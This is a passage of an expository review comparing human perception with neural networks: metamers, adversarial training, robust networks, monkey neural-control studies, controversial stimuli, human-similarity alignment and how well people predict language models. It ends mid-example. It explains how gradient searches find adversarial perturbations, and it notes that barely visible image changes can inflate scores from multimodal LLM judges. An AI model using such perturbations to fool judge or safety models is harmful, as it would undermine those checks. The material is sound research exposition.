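- People told a processed phrase from the same clip played backwards 70.6% of the time, and 63.8% in a repeat of the experiment.
- When they heard one clip at a time, they correctly judged whether it contained speech 62.2% of the time.
- They chose the missing last word of a familiar phrase, such as "milk" after "It is no use crying over spilled", 67.6% of the time.
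- In a version that revealed the two words only after the clip had finished, they were right on 69.8% of the trials in which they played it once.
- They solved spoken sums such as "six minus two" 64.6% of the time.

People did just as well, at 67.8%, on the sums where choosing the smaller answer after catching only "minus" would have misled them. On the other sums, that strategy could have improved on guessing. The phrases with a missing word came from the 20 clips that people had found easiest to recognise as speech, so scores on them probably overstate how intelligible the clips were in general.

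This also matters for the metamer experiments, because Feather and colleagues' listeners had to type the word they heard, which is close to transcription. If people had to choose between two words instead, they might turn out to get some information from late-stage sound metamers even when they cannot name the word. But the corresponding image task was a forced choice among 16 categories, and recognition still fell to near chance. Nanda and colleagues' participants did little better than chance with a standard network's metamers even when they had only three photographs to choose from.

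### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that differences in behaviour can mislead, because a system's performance on a test may not show its competence, meaning what it knows. Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that appears to float unsupported. Poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance in 1965, and researchers now apply it to language models, as in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024).

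To make comparisons fairer, Firestone recommends giving machines human limitations, giving people machine limitations, or adapting the task to each. His example of the first is Elsayed and colleagues' model of the eye, and his example of the second is Zhou and Firestone's fixed list of labels. AlexNet has to choose one of its thousand labels, so its answer can't distinguish a picture that only resembles a bagel from one that appears to show a real bagel. For the third, he cites research on how recognition fails as a picture shrinks to a small patch. People's accuracy drops suddenly at a certain size. Networks' accuracy seemed to decline gradually, but it showed the same sudden drop when the researchers chose patches suited to the networks.

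The evidence for the first example has since weakened. Elsayed and colleagues suspected that the model of the eye was important, and Firestone's interpretation depends on it. Veerabadran and colleagues tested far more participants and could not detect a reliably strong increase in human bias from including the eye model.

Fair tests can also confirm a difference between people and networks, as in Firestone's example of judging whether two shapes are the same. In a 2018 study, nine convolutional networks performed at or near chance on such problems. People learn one of these problems from six examples, but the best network was not significantly above chance on it after a million. Neither eyesight nor the choice of labels could explain the gap.

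The difference in sensitivity to perturbations also meets Firestone's standard. People and the network made the same two-way choice about perturbed images, without having to name anything, and people scored 52% while the network scored 85.3%. Eyesight and lapses of attention could explain part of this gap, but the experiments do not show how much. For now it is reasonable to treat most of the difference as real.

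The shared bias therefore mainly changes how to describe excess sensitivity. People respond slightly to the patterns that fool networks, so Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust features are better described as patterns that people barely use than as ones they never use. Still, these patterns can change a network's answer, and they almost never change the answer of a person who can look at a single picture for as long as they like. The bias has little bearing on excess invariance, because a slight response to a perturbation does not help anyone see a bear in a metamer that looks like static.

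## Whether adversarial training gives networks human categories

Perturbations made with standard networks barely affect people, but those made with adversarially trained networks affect them strongly. This is some of the best evidence that adversarial training makes networks more like people. However, a network can respond to the same features as people and still have a different boundary between two categories.

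### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss L(θ, x, y), a penalty that is high when the network gives the correct label y of an image x a low probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use the loss on the worst permitted version of each image instead:

min over θ of the average of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

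The inner maximum is an attack that searches for the change to each training image, within the perturbation budget ε, that raises the loss most. The attack takes a small step that raises the loss, moves the image back within the budget if the step took it outside, and repeats. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.

If the loss were close to zero even for the worst permitted changes, no permitted change could alter the network's answer on those images. The algorithm is not guaranteed to find the worst change. But when Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, it reached very similar losses every time. Much worse changes are therefore probably hard to find with this algorithm.

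The earlier example with two numbers shows why adversarial training discourages the use of faint features. An average cat is (1, 0.02) and an average dog is (−1, −0.02). If the budget lets each number change by 0.04, the attack can turn the average cat into (0.96, −0.02). The second number now matches the average dog's, so giving it any weight does more harm than good, while the first number is almost as useful as before.

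The adversarial training objective covers only images within ε of a training photograph. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 per pixel value allows a Euclidean distance of at most 6.1, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart, according to *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023). Only experiments can show how the training affects a network's response to images further away.

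### Rebuilding a picture from its activations

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) altered one photograph until a network's activations matched those for another, much as Ilyas and colleagues did to make training images. With a standard ResNet-50, the altered image usually still looked like the starting photograph. With a robust ResNet-50, it looked like the target, whatever the starting photograph, even when the target came from a category absent from the training data.

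The researchers then limited how far the search could move from the starting photograph. A small change was enough to match the target's activations closely in the standard network, but the robust network required a change much larger than the perturbations it had been trained on. Training on small perturbations had therefore affected its response to much larger ones. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that training a network to ignore perturbations that people ignore encourages it to use features that people use.

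They judged the pictures by eye and ran no experiment with participants. But Feather and colleagues' participants also found robust networks' metamers easier to recognise, though metamers from late stages were still not fully recognisable.

### Moving people's answers to a chosen category

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo tested whether image perturbations that change a robust network's classifications also change people's. They made the perturbations with a standard ResNet-50 and three robust versions of it. The 119 participants saw each image for 0.2 seconds and chose among nine kinds of animal.

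At a Euclidean budget of 30, perturbations from a robust network changed people's answers about 90% of the time. When the researchers tried to make an image look like a target category, such as making a dog look like a crab, people chose the target about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations from the standard network had little effect on people's answers and did not move them towards the target. The robust network's perturbations also worked on photographs from the internet and social media, where people chose the target 55% of the time.

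A budget of 30 is large enough to change every pixel value by nearly 8% of its range, about five times the usual ImageNet limit. People can still recognise photographs with random noise of this size, but Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of only 19, so it is unsurprising that some change of size 30 can alter what people see.

Perturbations made with the robust network changed people's answers, but blending in a photograph of the target animal, under the same limit on perturbation size, did not make people choose that animal more often than at baseline. The robust network must therefore respond to some of the features people use to recognise a crab, and its gradients can be used to add those features efficiently. The match is incomplete, because perturbations had to be about twice as strong to affect people as much as they affected a second robust network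 of the same design.

### Evidence from neurons

Nobody has yet shown McNeal and Ratan Murty's perturbed images to people in a scanner, but researchers have run comparable tests on macaques while recording from the inferior temporal cortex.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's brain, each picking up the activity of several neurons. Over six days, they fitted a robust network to the responses, used it to make perturbed images for each site, showed these to the monkey and refitted the network with the new responses.

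The sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two robust networks. The sites may be more sensitive than measured, because the researchers could attack them only through an imperfect model.

On average, a perturbation of size 4 was enough to make a site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred category as to one from its most preferred. At size 10, such pictures produced 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the preferred category, yet they usually did not look like that category. Guo and colleagues suggest that either people's recognition is less robust than it seems, or the brain corrects such errors by combining signals from many neurons or at a later stage. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's results give some support to the first possibility, though changing most people's answers required larger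 perturbations.

These results suggest that adversarial training brings a network's sensitivity close to that of individual neural sites, but they do not show that the network and the neurons respond to the same things. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*. They used a standard and a robust ResNet-50 to build encoding models of face-selective areas in two macaques, and the two kinds of encoding model predicted responses to ordinary photographs about equally well. They then used each encoding model to alter ten photographs, making 11 versions of each that were meant to lower or raise a site's response in equal steps.

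| Correlation between intended and measured responses, five sites per monkey | Robust ResNet-50 | Standard ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey 1 | 0.855 | 0.470 |
| Monkey 2 | 0.711 | 0.308 |

The robust network's images emphasised the outlines of faces, while the standard network's emphasised textures such as hair and fur. Prince and colleagues also made images for which one model predicted a strong response and the other a weak one. Only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the recorded responses. Wang (2025) reports in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* that the adversarially trained ResNet and vision transformer again controlled neurons consistently in a larger version of the experiment, with five macaques and ten networks.

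In *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) explain how a model can predict a neuron's responses well but fail to control them. Suppose a neuron responds only to shape, but the regression gives equal weight to shape and to a fine texture. Because the texture varies little among natural photographs, this mistake barely affects predictions for them. But an image designed to raise the predicted response changes shape and texture equally. Only the change in shape affects the neuron, so its response rises half as much as predicted.

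Control over neural activity has improved but is still inexact. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used a network to design nearly imperceptible image changes. These strongly raised activity at chosen neural sites and had much smaller effects on others. The network correctly predicted which combinations of sites would be easiest to influence, but it generally overestimated the size of the effect.

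### Images that divide robust networks

The experiments so far mostly used a network's own gradients to change photographs. A stricter test uses controversial stimuli, inputs synthesised so that two models confidently disagree about them. In a 2020 study of small images, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte found that people tended to agree with robust networks rather than standard ones. But when both networks were robust, the images were often unrecognisable, so people's answers were weak evidence of where they place the boundary between two categories.

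Reznik and colleagues avoided this problem by searching only among images from BigGAN, a network that turns lists of numbers into pictures resembling photographs. For each image, they chose two robust classifiers, f and g, and two categories, A and B, and minimised

−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x)

where f(A | x) is the probability that f gives to category A for image x. If f gives "lion" a probability of 0.9 and g gives "race car" 0.9, the total is about 0.2. If f is 99% confident of "lion" but g gives "race car" only 1%, the total is about 4.6. The search can therefore succeed only if both networks are confident of different answers.

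An evolutionary algorithm adjusted 130 numbers, of which 128 control the picture's appearance and two set the mix of the two categories. In each of up to 500 rounds, it tried 22 candidates and shifted its search towards the better ones. It used only the classifiers' probabilities, not their gradients, so the method could also work on closed models whose probabilities are available.

The four classifiers were ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L, all adversarially trained with a budget of 4/255. The researchers used eight categories, including lions, tailed frogs, container ships and race cars, so there were 56 ways to assign two different categories to each of the six pairs of classifiers. They kept the three most controversial images for each assignment in each pair, or 1,008 in all.

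Sixty participants each judged 168 images, so every image received ten judgements. With no time limit, they chose between the two networks' labels and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The table shows how well networks and other people predicted an individual's choices.

| Prediction from | Images | Agreement with individual choices |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four networks | Made to divide that network from another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
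| Majority of the nine other people | The same images | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| Each of the four networks | Made for pairs of the other three | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks | All 1,008 | 67.3% on average |
| One other person | All 1,008 | 81.3% on average |

### Why the four networks had to average 50%

The experiment's design fixes the average of the first row at 50%, though that row looks like the most striking result. Two networks always gave opposite answers and people had to choose between them, so every choice agreed with exactly one network. If 58% of choices match one network, 42% must match the other. The four scores were 51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6%. Their average would be the same if people answered at random or if all four networks were nearly perfect.

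Individual scores could still vary, since a network scored 85.5% to 87.9% when Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed its predictions. The real scores therefore show that none of the four networks was much closer to people than the others on these images.

These scores do not show how far any of the networks is from people. Suppose two networks each disagree with people on 1% of images, and never on the same ones. On the images where the networks disagree with each other, each is wrong half the time, so both score 50%. They would also score 50% if each disagreed with people on 30% of images. If one disagreed on 1% and the other on 2%, the scores would be 67% and 33%. Equal scores suggest similar error rates, which may be high or low.

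Agreement also stayed near 50% on images that all ten participants classified the same way, and on choices that participants called certain. The same constraint forced both averages to be about 50%, so these results cannot show that the networks are no better on clear images.

It does show that the disagreements extend to unambiguous pictures. On every image with a unanimous human answer, one of the two robust networks favoured a category that nobody chose. All four networks made many such errors. On the most controversial third of the images, they gave their target category an average probability of 0.99 relative to the alternative. Robustness to small perturbations evidently does not prevent confident mistakes on images that people find clear.

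Reznik and colleagues also used a score from −1 to 1 that takes confidence into account, so the design does not force its average to be zero. The score was slightly but reliably above zero for ResNet-101 (0.10) and ConvNeXt-L (0.15), but not for the two transformers. Even the better scores were far below the scores for other people's answers.

### Networks that the search did not target

The results for images made for other pairs are stronger evidence. A network outside the pair could agree with people on every image, so its score is not held at 50%. If it shared people's categories, it should have predicted individual choices about 86% of the time, as other people's majority judgements did. The four networks predicted them 64.6% to 72.0% of the time.

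The 17 further networks came from RobustBench and were not used to make any of the images. Their scores ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%, with an average of 67.3%, about halfway between the score for guessing and the score for the majority answer of other people. They also agreed with individual participants 14 percentage points less often than participants agreed with one another, so differences among people cannot account for the gap.

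The 17 networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so they do not share an alternative set of categories either. The four original networks did much better when the search had not targeted them, which suggests that many of the errors are specific to individual networks, like the idiosyncratic invariances that metamers reveal.

These percentages do not estimate agreement on ordinary photographs, because the study used only images that two robust networks had classified differently. If other robust networks share some of that pair's weaknesses, this choice of images lowers their scores too. The results show that adversarial training was not enough to give the classifiers human categories, but they do not show whether it brought the classifiers closer to people, because the study tested no standard networks on these images.

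Among the 17 networks, the more robust ones were not significantly closer to people, but with so few networks a moderate relationship could go undetected. The choice of norm may also matter. Reznik and colleagues' networks were all trained with the maximum norm, whereas Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo relied mainly on Euclidean distance and found that maximum-norm training gave much weaker control over people's answers.

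### Whether robust networks converge

If adversarial training led every network to the same solution, two robust networks would rarely disagree. In 2022, Jones and colleagues proposed that robust networks for a given task learn similar representations whatever their design. Their evidence was largely high CKA scores for networks trained on ImageNet. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich repeated the comparison with four similarity measures and two more datasets in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025).

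On ImageNet, activations became more alike by all four measures as robustness increased. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-category version of ImageNet, three of the four measures showed no significant trend for ordinary images. But activations for model metamers became more alike on all three datasets, which suggests that robust networks rely on more of the same features.

On ordinary images, however, more robust networks gave the same answer as one another less often. This may be partly because they are less accurate, and networks that make more mistakes have more ways to differ. But when Klabunde and colleagues replaced the final layers of robust ImageNet networks with newly trained ones, the networks usually agreed more, even though they had become less accurate. Lower accuracy therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and much of the disagreement seems to arise in the final layer.

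Networks and people can respond to the same features but draw the line between categories in different places, which helps to reconcile the evidence for and against human-like categories. Suppose an image contains dog features with a strength of 3 and lion features with a strength of 2. A network that weights them equally answers "dog", while one that gives lion features double weight answers "lion". Adding more dog features still moves both networks, and people, towards "dog".

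Adversarial training thus makes a network less sensitive to changes that people barely notice, and more sensitive to features that people can see and that drive neurons in the visual cortex. It does not determine how the network weighs those features when an image contains evidence for two categories. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* reviews studies showing that robust networks still differ from people in which images they misclassify. Reznik and colleagues suggest training classifiers to model what the images in each category look like as well as to assign labels. Such classifiers predicted people's choices better on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but their effect on category boundaries has not been tested at the scale of ImageNet.

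## Whether shared similarity structure lets people predict generalization

If a network judges familiar pictures alike and unlike much as people do, people tend to expect it to treat new pictures as they would. The reasoning behind this expectation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. On the inputs that researchers have tested, the network's similarity structure matches people's.
2. A match on those inputs shows that the network and people share a concept, such as "dog".
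3. A shared concept sorts new inputs in the same way.
4. People can therefore predict what the network will do with new inputs.

### How close the match is

Some networks match people closely on the inputs tested. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, showed 473 people sets of three pictures and asked which was least like the other two. For a network, they paired the two pictures with the most similar activations and counted the third as the odd one out. Some sets contrasted very different kinds of things, some came from within one category, and some tested the boundary between categories. Random guessing would agree with people a third of the time.

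| Agreement with the majority of people | Very different things | Within a category | Category boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One other person | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |
| ViT-L, an image classifier | 35.5% | 40.8% | 93.7% |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 57.4% | 57.7% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, answering a written question | 61.3% | 61.3% | 89.9% |
| ViT-L after training on human-like similarities | 68.6% | 59.5% | 94.2% |

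A network can score higher than a person here because a majority vote is less erratic than one person's choice. ViT-L did so at category boundaries, but was close to guessing when the three pictures showed very different things. A related network, ViT-B, had similar activations for lizards and for some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. A network that matches people on one kind of comparison therefore may not match them on another.

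Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, found a close match between models and people in a narrower domain. They had models rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs among 360 photographs of rocks, and turned each model's ratings into an eight-dimensional map on which similar rocks lie close together. The map from GPT-4o, which takes in images and text, correlated strongly with the human dimensions for lightness (0.93), shininess (0.91) and grain size (0.86), but less strongly with the one for red-green hue (0.32).

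They then used the maps to predict how people sort 120 of the rocks into ten categories. GPT-4o's map accounted for 89.5% of the variation in people's choices, compared with 83.5% for a map built from human similarity ratings and 55.0% for one from ResNet-50. The human map was at a disadvantage because most pairs had only one or two ratings. When the researchers added five more features that people had rated, GPT-4o's lead narrowed, with its map at 92.8% and the human map at 92.1%. This is impressive evidence of a match, but it shows that a model can help predict people, which is the reverse of what the argument concludes.

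### Two meanings of a shared concept

The argument relies on the word "concept", which can mean two things. If a concept is a pattern of similarities among the inputs tested, a match shows a shared concept by definition but implies nothing about other inputs. If a concept is a way of sorting every possible input, sharing it does guarantee that the network will treat new inputs as people do, but a match on a limited set of inputs cannot establish that the concept is shared. For example, the shape and texture systems described earlier matched perfectly on four images but disagreed about the fifth.

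A more modest version of the argument treats a match as evidence of a shared concept. This evidence is stronger when a network with a different concept would be less likely to match. Suppose a network is equally likely to rely on shape, as people mostly do, or on texture. If a shape network has a 90% chance of matching people on ordinary photographs and a texture network has an 80% chance, a match raises the probability that the network relies on shape only from 50% to 53%. Now suppose the test includes pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, so that a texture network has only a 10% chance of matching while a shape network still has a 90% chance. A match then raises the probability that the network relies on shape from 50% to 90%.

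Muttenthaler and colleagues ran this more informative kind of test, comparing a network trained towards human similarity judgements with an unaligned baseline on cases where the two disagreed. Every participant agreed more with the human-aligned network. The test covers only the differences between those two networks, so it cannot rule out a concept that both share and people lack.

In discussing their own result, Sanders and colleagues similarly caution that closely matching maps do not guarantee that a model uses the same features or calculations as people. They suggest checking which parts of a picture determine a model's ratings.

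### Where a new input falls on the map

The model of categorisation that Sanders and colleagues used also helps to explain why agreement on familiar inputs may not extend to new ones. It assumes that people compare a new item with remembered examples. The similarity between two items that lie a distance d apart on the map is

s = e^(−cd)

where c sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. In the simplest version, the probability of choosing a category is the new item's total similarity to that category's examples, divided by its total similarity to all the examples.

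Suppose the only remembered examples are a dog and a cat that lie 3 apart, and c is 1. A person places a new animal between them, 1 from the dog and 2 from the cat. The similarities are about 0.37 and 0.14, so the person answers "dog" with a probability of 73%. A network with the same two examples, the same distance between them and the same rule might place the new animal 2 from the dog and 1 from the cat, in which case it would answer "dog" with a probability of 27%.

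Any similarity test on the two familiar animals would give the same result for the person and the network. They differ in where they place the new animal, which depends on the features they use. A late-stage metamer of a bear photograph is an extreme case, because the network places it almost exactly where it places the photograph, while people may see only static. Even when a network and a person place an item in the same spot, they can put the boundary between categories in different places, as seems to happen with robust networks.

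### What alignment with people improves

Even if similarity structure does not determine how a network will treat new inputs, it might still make human-like treatment more likely. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, give a theoretical reason to expect some benefit. In their model, a teacher helps a student to locate a new object by answering questions such as "Is it closer to the cup or to the shoe?" The student interprets the answers using its own similarity structure. If the two disagree on a share ε of such comparisons, each answer provides

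C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of usable information. With no disagreement, that is one bit per answer. When ε is 0.1, it is 0.53 bits, so the student needs almost twice as many answers. At 0.3 it needs more than eight times as many, and at 0.5 the answers are useless. When ε is 0.9, each answer is again worth 0.53 bits, because a student who knows that most answers are the wrong way round can reverse them all. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relationship, in which students with very high or very low alignment learn from fewer examples than those in between.

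Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured how closely 491 image networks aligned with human similarity judgements, using more than 425,000 judgements from 1,200 people. They then measured how well each network learned the categories of CIFAR-100 from a few labelled images per category. The most aligned networks learned best, and the least aligned tended to outperform those in the middle.

They also looked at accuracy on three unusual sets of images. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that mislead most ImageNet networks, ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other depictions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches. The table shows average accuracy when alignment is measured by the correlation with people's similarity ratings.

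| Images | Five most aligned networks | Five networks nearest the average | Five least aligned networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

These differences are large, but the groups are small and may also differ in general ability. A network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs correlates at 0.81 to 0.86 with its accuracy on these three sets. After correcting for ordinary accuracy, Sucholutsky and Griffiths found a correlation of 0.17 to 0.24 between a network's accuracy on each set and how far its alignment was from the average, in either direction. These correlations are statistically reliable but account for only about 3% to 6% of the remaining variation. For learning from a single example, the figure was about 20%.

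The test of the U shape also does not quite match the theory, because it measures distance from the average network's alignment rather than from 50% agreement. A network with low alignment may also learn well for reasons unrelated to reversing human judgements. The BEiT family of vision transformers, for instance, had very low alignment but learned well from few examples. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that high alignment is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary. They also found that alignment measured on photographs of objects was less useful for predicting how well networks learn to classify pictures of clothing, and less useful still for handwritten digits.

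### Training networks on human similarity judgements

A correlation across networks cannot show that alignment causes the benefits. Muttenthaler and colleagues provide better evidence because they changed networks' alignment through training. They started with 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people about which of three objects was the odd one out. They adjusted one network's activations to reproduce these choices and people's uncertainty about them. They then used this network to estimate human-like similarities for sets of three ImageNet photographs, and trained other networks to reproduce its estimates.

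Part of what those networks learned came from the teacher's own abilities rather than from human judgements. On sets of very different things, for example, ViT-B's agreement with people rose from 36.1% to 56.2% when it learned from an unadjusted teacher, and to 67.7% when it learned from the human-aligned one. Learning from the unadjusted teacher was therefore enough to produce nearly two-thirds of the improvement.

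The full procedure also improved performance on other tasks. When networks had only one labelled example per category, their accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. In another test, the categories stayed the same but their members changed, so a network might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to recognise poodles. All the networks improved on all four versions of this test.

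On ImageNet-A, accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points on average. The gains were smaller on corrupted photographs (1.8 points) and on artistic renditions (1.4 points), and two of the networks got slightly worse. Even after this training, a ViT-B classifier correctly labeled 77.6% of ordinary ImageNet photographs but only 15.2% of those in ImageNet-A.

### Familiar, shifted and searched-for inputs

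How much all this helps someone to predict a network depends on where the new inputs come from.

- **Inputs like those tested.** If new photographs come from the same source as the test photographs, the rate at which the network and people agreed in the test is a direct estimate of how often they will agree in future.
- **Naturally shifted inputs.** Other breeds of dog, sketches and blurred photographs differ from the test images, but nobody chose them by examining this particular network. Human-like similarity structure raises accuracy here on average, by an amount that varies with the network and the type of shift.
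- **Inputs found by search.** Someone, or some algorithm, uses the network's own responses to find inputs that it misjudges. Metamers, adversarial perturbations and controversial stimuli all belong here.

The robustness experiments in both positive studies used fixed collections of images, with no metamers or optimised perturbations. ImageNet-A comes closest, because its photographs were hard for earlier networks, but nobody selected them for their effect on the aligned networks. Success with naturally shifted images is also a poor guide to what a search for metamers or adversarial perturbations would find. Feather and colleagues, for instance, found no detectable relationship between a network's accuracy on unusual images and how well people recognised its metamers.

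Sucholutsky and Griffiths define adversarial examples as objects for which a network and a person disagree as much as possible about similarity to other objects. They offer a theorem that a network with higher average alignment is also more robust to these worst cases. But the proof assumes that each disagreement is an independent random event, which almost rules out serious worst cases from the start.

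Average alignment constrains the worst case much less than the theorem suggests, because a real network's disagreements with people come in clusters. If the network mistakes a picture of a bicycle for a bear, it gets most comparisons between bicycles and bears wrong at once for that picture. Independent disagreements would be spread much more evenly. With 100 familiar objects, each new object takes part in 4,950 comparisons. If a network disagreed with people on 10% of comparisons, and the disagreements were independent, an object would have 495 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 21. An object with disagreements on half its comparisons would be 94 standard deviations above the average, so no realistic search would find one.

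### What a search adds

A simple calculation shows how an error can be too rare for a test to reveal and still be easy to find. Suppose a network confidently misjudges 1 candidate input in 10,000. The probability that a random sample of 1,000 contains at least one such input is

1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

A test of 1,000 random inputs would therefore find no errors about nine times out of ten. A search through 100,000 candidates would find ten errors on average, and the probability of finding at least one is about 99.995%. Testing more random inputs helps only slowly. If 1,000 of them produce no errors, a researcher can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 0.3%, which is 30 times the true rate of 0.01% in this example.

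Random search is also very inefficient. In the earlier example of a linear unit, a change aligned with the weights was 388 times as effective as a typical random change of the same size. Following the gradient produces this effect in a single step, whereas someone could test random noise indefinitely without seeing it. A model's error rate on random inputs can therefore be effectively zero even when a gradient search almost always finds an error.

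KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person, had a weakness that its results in ordinary games did not reveal. In 2022 and 2023, researchers trained an opponent specifically to beat it. The opponent played so badly that amateurs could beat it, but it won most of its games against KataGo. Its main strategy was to surround a large ring of KataGo's stones, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late to save them.

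A strong amateur then studied the strategy and used it to beat KataGo repeatedly without help from a computer. This also shows that people can predict a network without sharing its concepts. Once a search has revealed an error, people can learn when to expect it, even if they would never make it themselves.

Companies and researchers use models as judges to score the quality of generated images or to decide whether an image is safe to publish, which gives people a motive to search for images that fool these judges. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, found that barely visible changes to an image can raise the score a judge gives it.

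### Whether synthetic inputs matter in practice

Someone might object that none of this matters to ordinary users. Cameras do not produce metamers that look like static, and a person sorting holiday photographs has no adversary. For that person, the network's record on ordinary photographs is a better guide than its behaviour on metamers. Strange inputs can exist without anyone ever coming across them, so a test made up of them is a poor measure of how often errors occur in normal use.

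The objection is weaker for systems that make many decisions. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, a service handling a million images a day would make about 100 confident mistakes daily, even if nobody tried to cause them.

It is weaker still when images are selected by score. Suppose a developer generates 100,000 images and keeps the ones that a judge model scores highest. If the judge greatly overrates 1 image in 10,000, about ten of the candidates will be overrated, and some of them will probably rank near the top. Choosing the highest scores therefore has the same effect as searching for the judge's mistakes, even if nobody intended that. Training another model to earn high scores from the judge favors these mistakes even more strongly.

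The objection also does not affect what synthetic inputs can reveal about how a network works. If people can't recognise a network's metamers, then people and the network don't sort all possible inputs the same way, even if no such image ever turns up in use. How much this difference affects the images that do turn up is still an open question.

### How well people predict language models

The original argument's conclusion is about what people can predict, so researchers can also test it directly. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of people forming expectations about language models, with questions from 79 tasks ranging from mathematics to law. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise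 the estimate.

Most random pairs of questions did not change people's estimates, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to. They trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when people would revise an estimate, and its accuracy indicates that people's expectations follow regular patterns. Given one pair that had led to a revision and one that had not, BERT identified which was which 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the model's earlier answer was right.

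To find out whether those expectations are accurate, Vafa and colleagues scored them with

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, b is the person's estimate of the probability of a correct answer, and α is the weight on wrong answers. They then scaled the average so that it runs from 0 to 1. A higher α represents a more cautious user, who relies on the model only when confidence is above α/(1 + α). The table shows the scores for three of the eight models tested.

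| Confidence that the user requires | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion parameters | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion parameters | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best for a user who requires 50% confidence and worst for one who requires 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can make people overconfident. In one example, Llama-2 correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps. People who saw this became more confident that the model would answer an almost identical question correctly, but it got that question wrong.

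However, the scores in the last column are very close together. At 99%, α is 99, so the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model on questions it got wrong. A score of 0.38 means that people gave the model roughly a 60% chance of being right on those questions, and they did so for every model. The scaling also removes most of the credit that GPT-4 would get for making fewer mistakes. So the result is better evidence that people have trouble predicting any model's errors than that GPT-4's errors are especially hard to predict.

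The expectations in this comparison also come from BERT's predictions of what people would think after seeing one answer. People who have used a model for months may predict its behavior better, and many more people have had that experience since 2024.

Vafa and colleagues also show that a more capable model can be less useful if people misjudge where it is reliable. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a user discovers this and uses it only for arithmetic, so every answer is correct. A second model can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. The user reasonably assumes that anyone who can do advanced calculus can do basic calculus, and uses the model equally for all three. A third of its answers are wrong, even though it can do more than the first model.

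### When human difficulty is a useful guide

Some later results are more encouraging. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares people with language models on 160 reasoning problems. People were right 84.6% of the time on problems that at least three-quarters of the models answered correctly, but only 48.7% of the time, about chance, on problems that at least three-quarters of the models got wrong. People could therefore use their own sense of difficulty as a rough guide to where these models would fail. However, this result compares people's accuracy with the models' and doesn't measure how well people predicted the models.

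Small changes to a problem can undermine such a guide. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models answered graduate economics problems with and without a red herring (a detail meant to mislead). When the models gave no explanations, the red herring reduced their average accuracy from 55.2% to 43.6%. Someone who relied on the original scores would have overestimated accuracy by about 12 percentage points. Red herrings can mislead students too, so this result is better evidence that the guide is fragile than that models differ from people.

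### Consistency on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, where people might expect the best current models to be entirely predictable. The questions were grouped into sets of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them.

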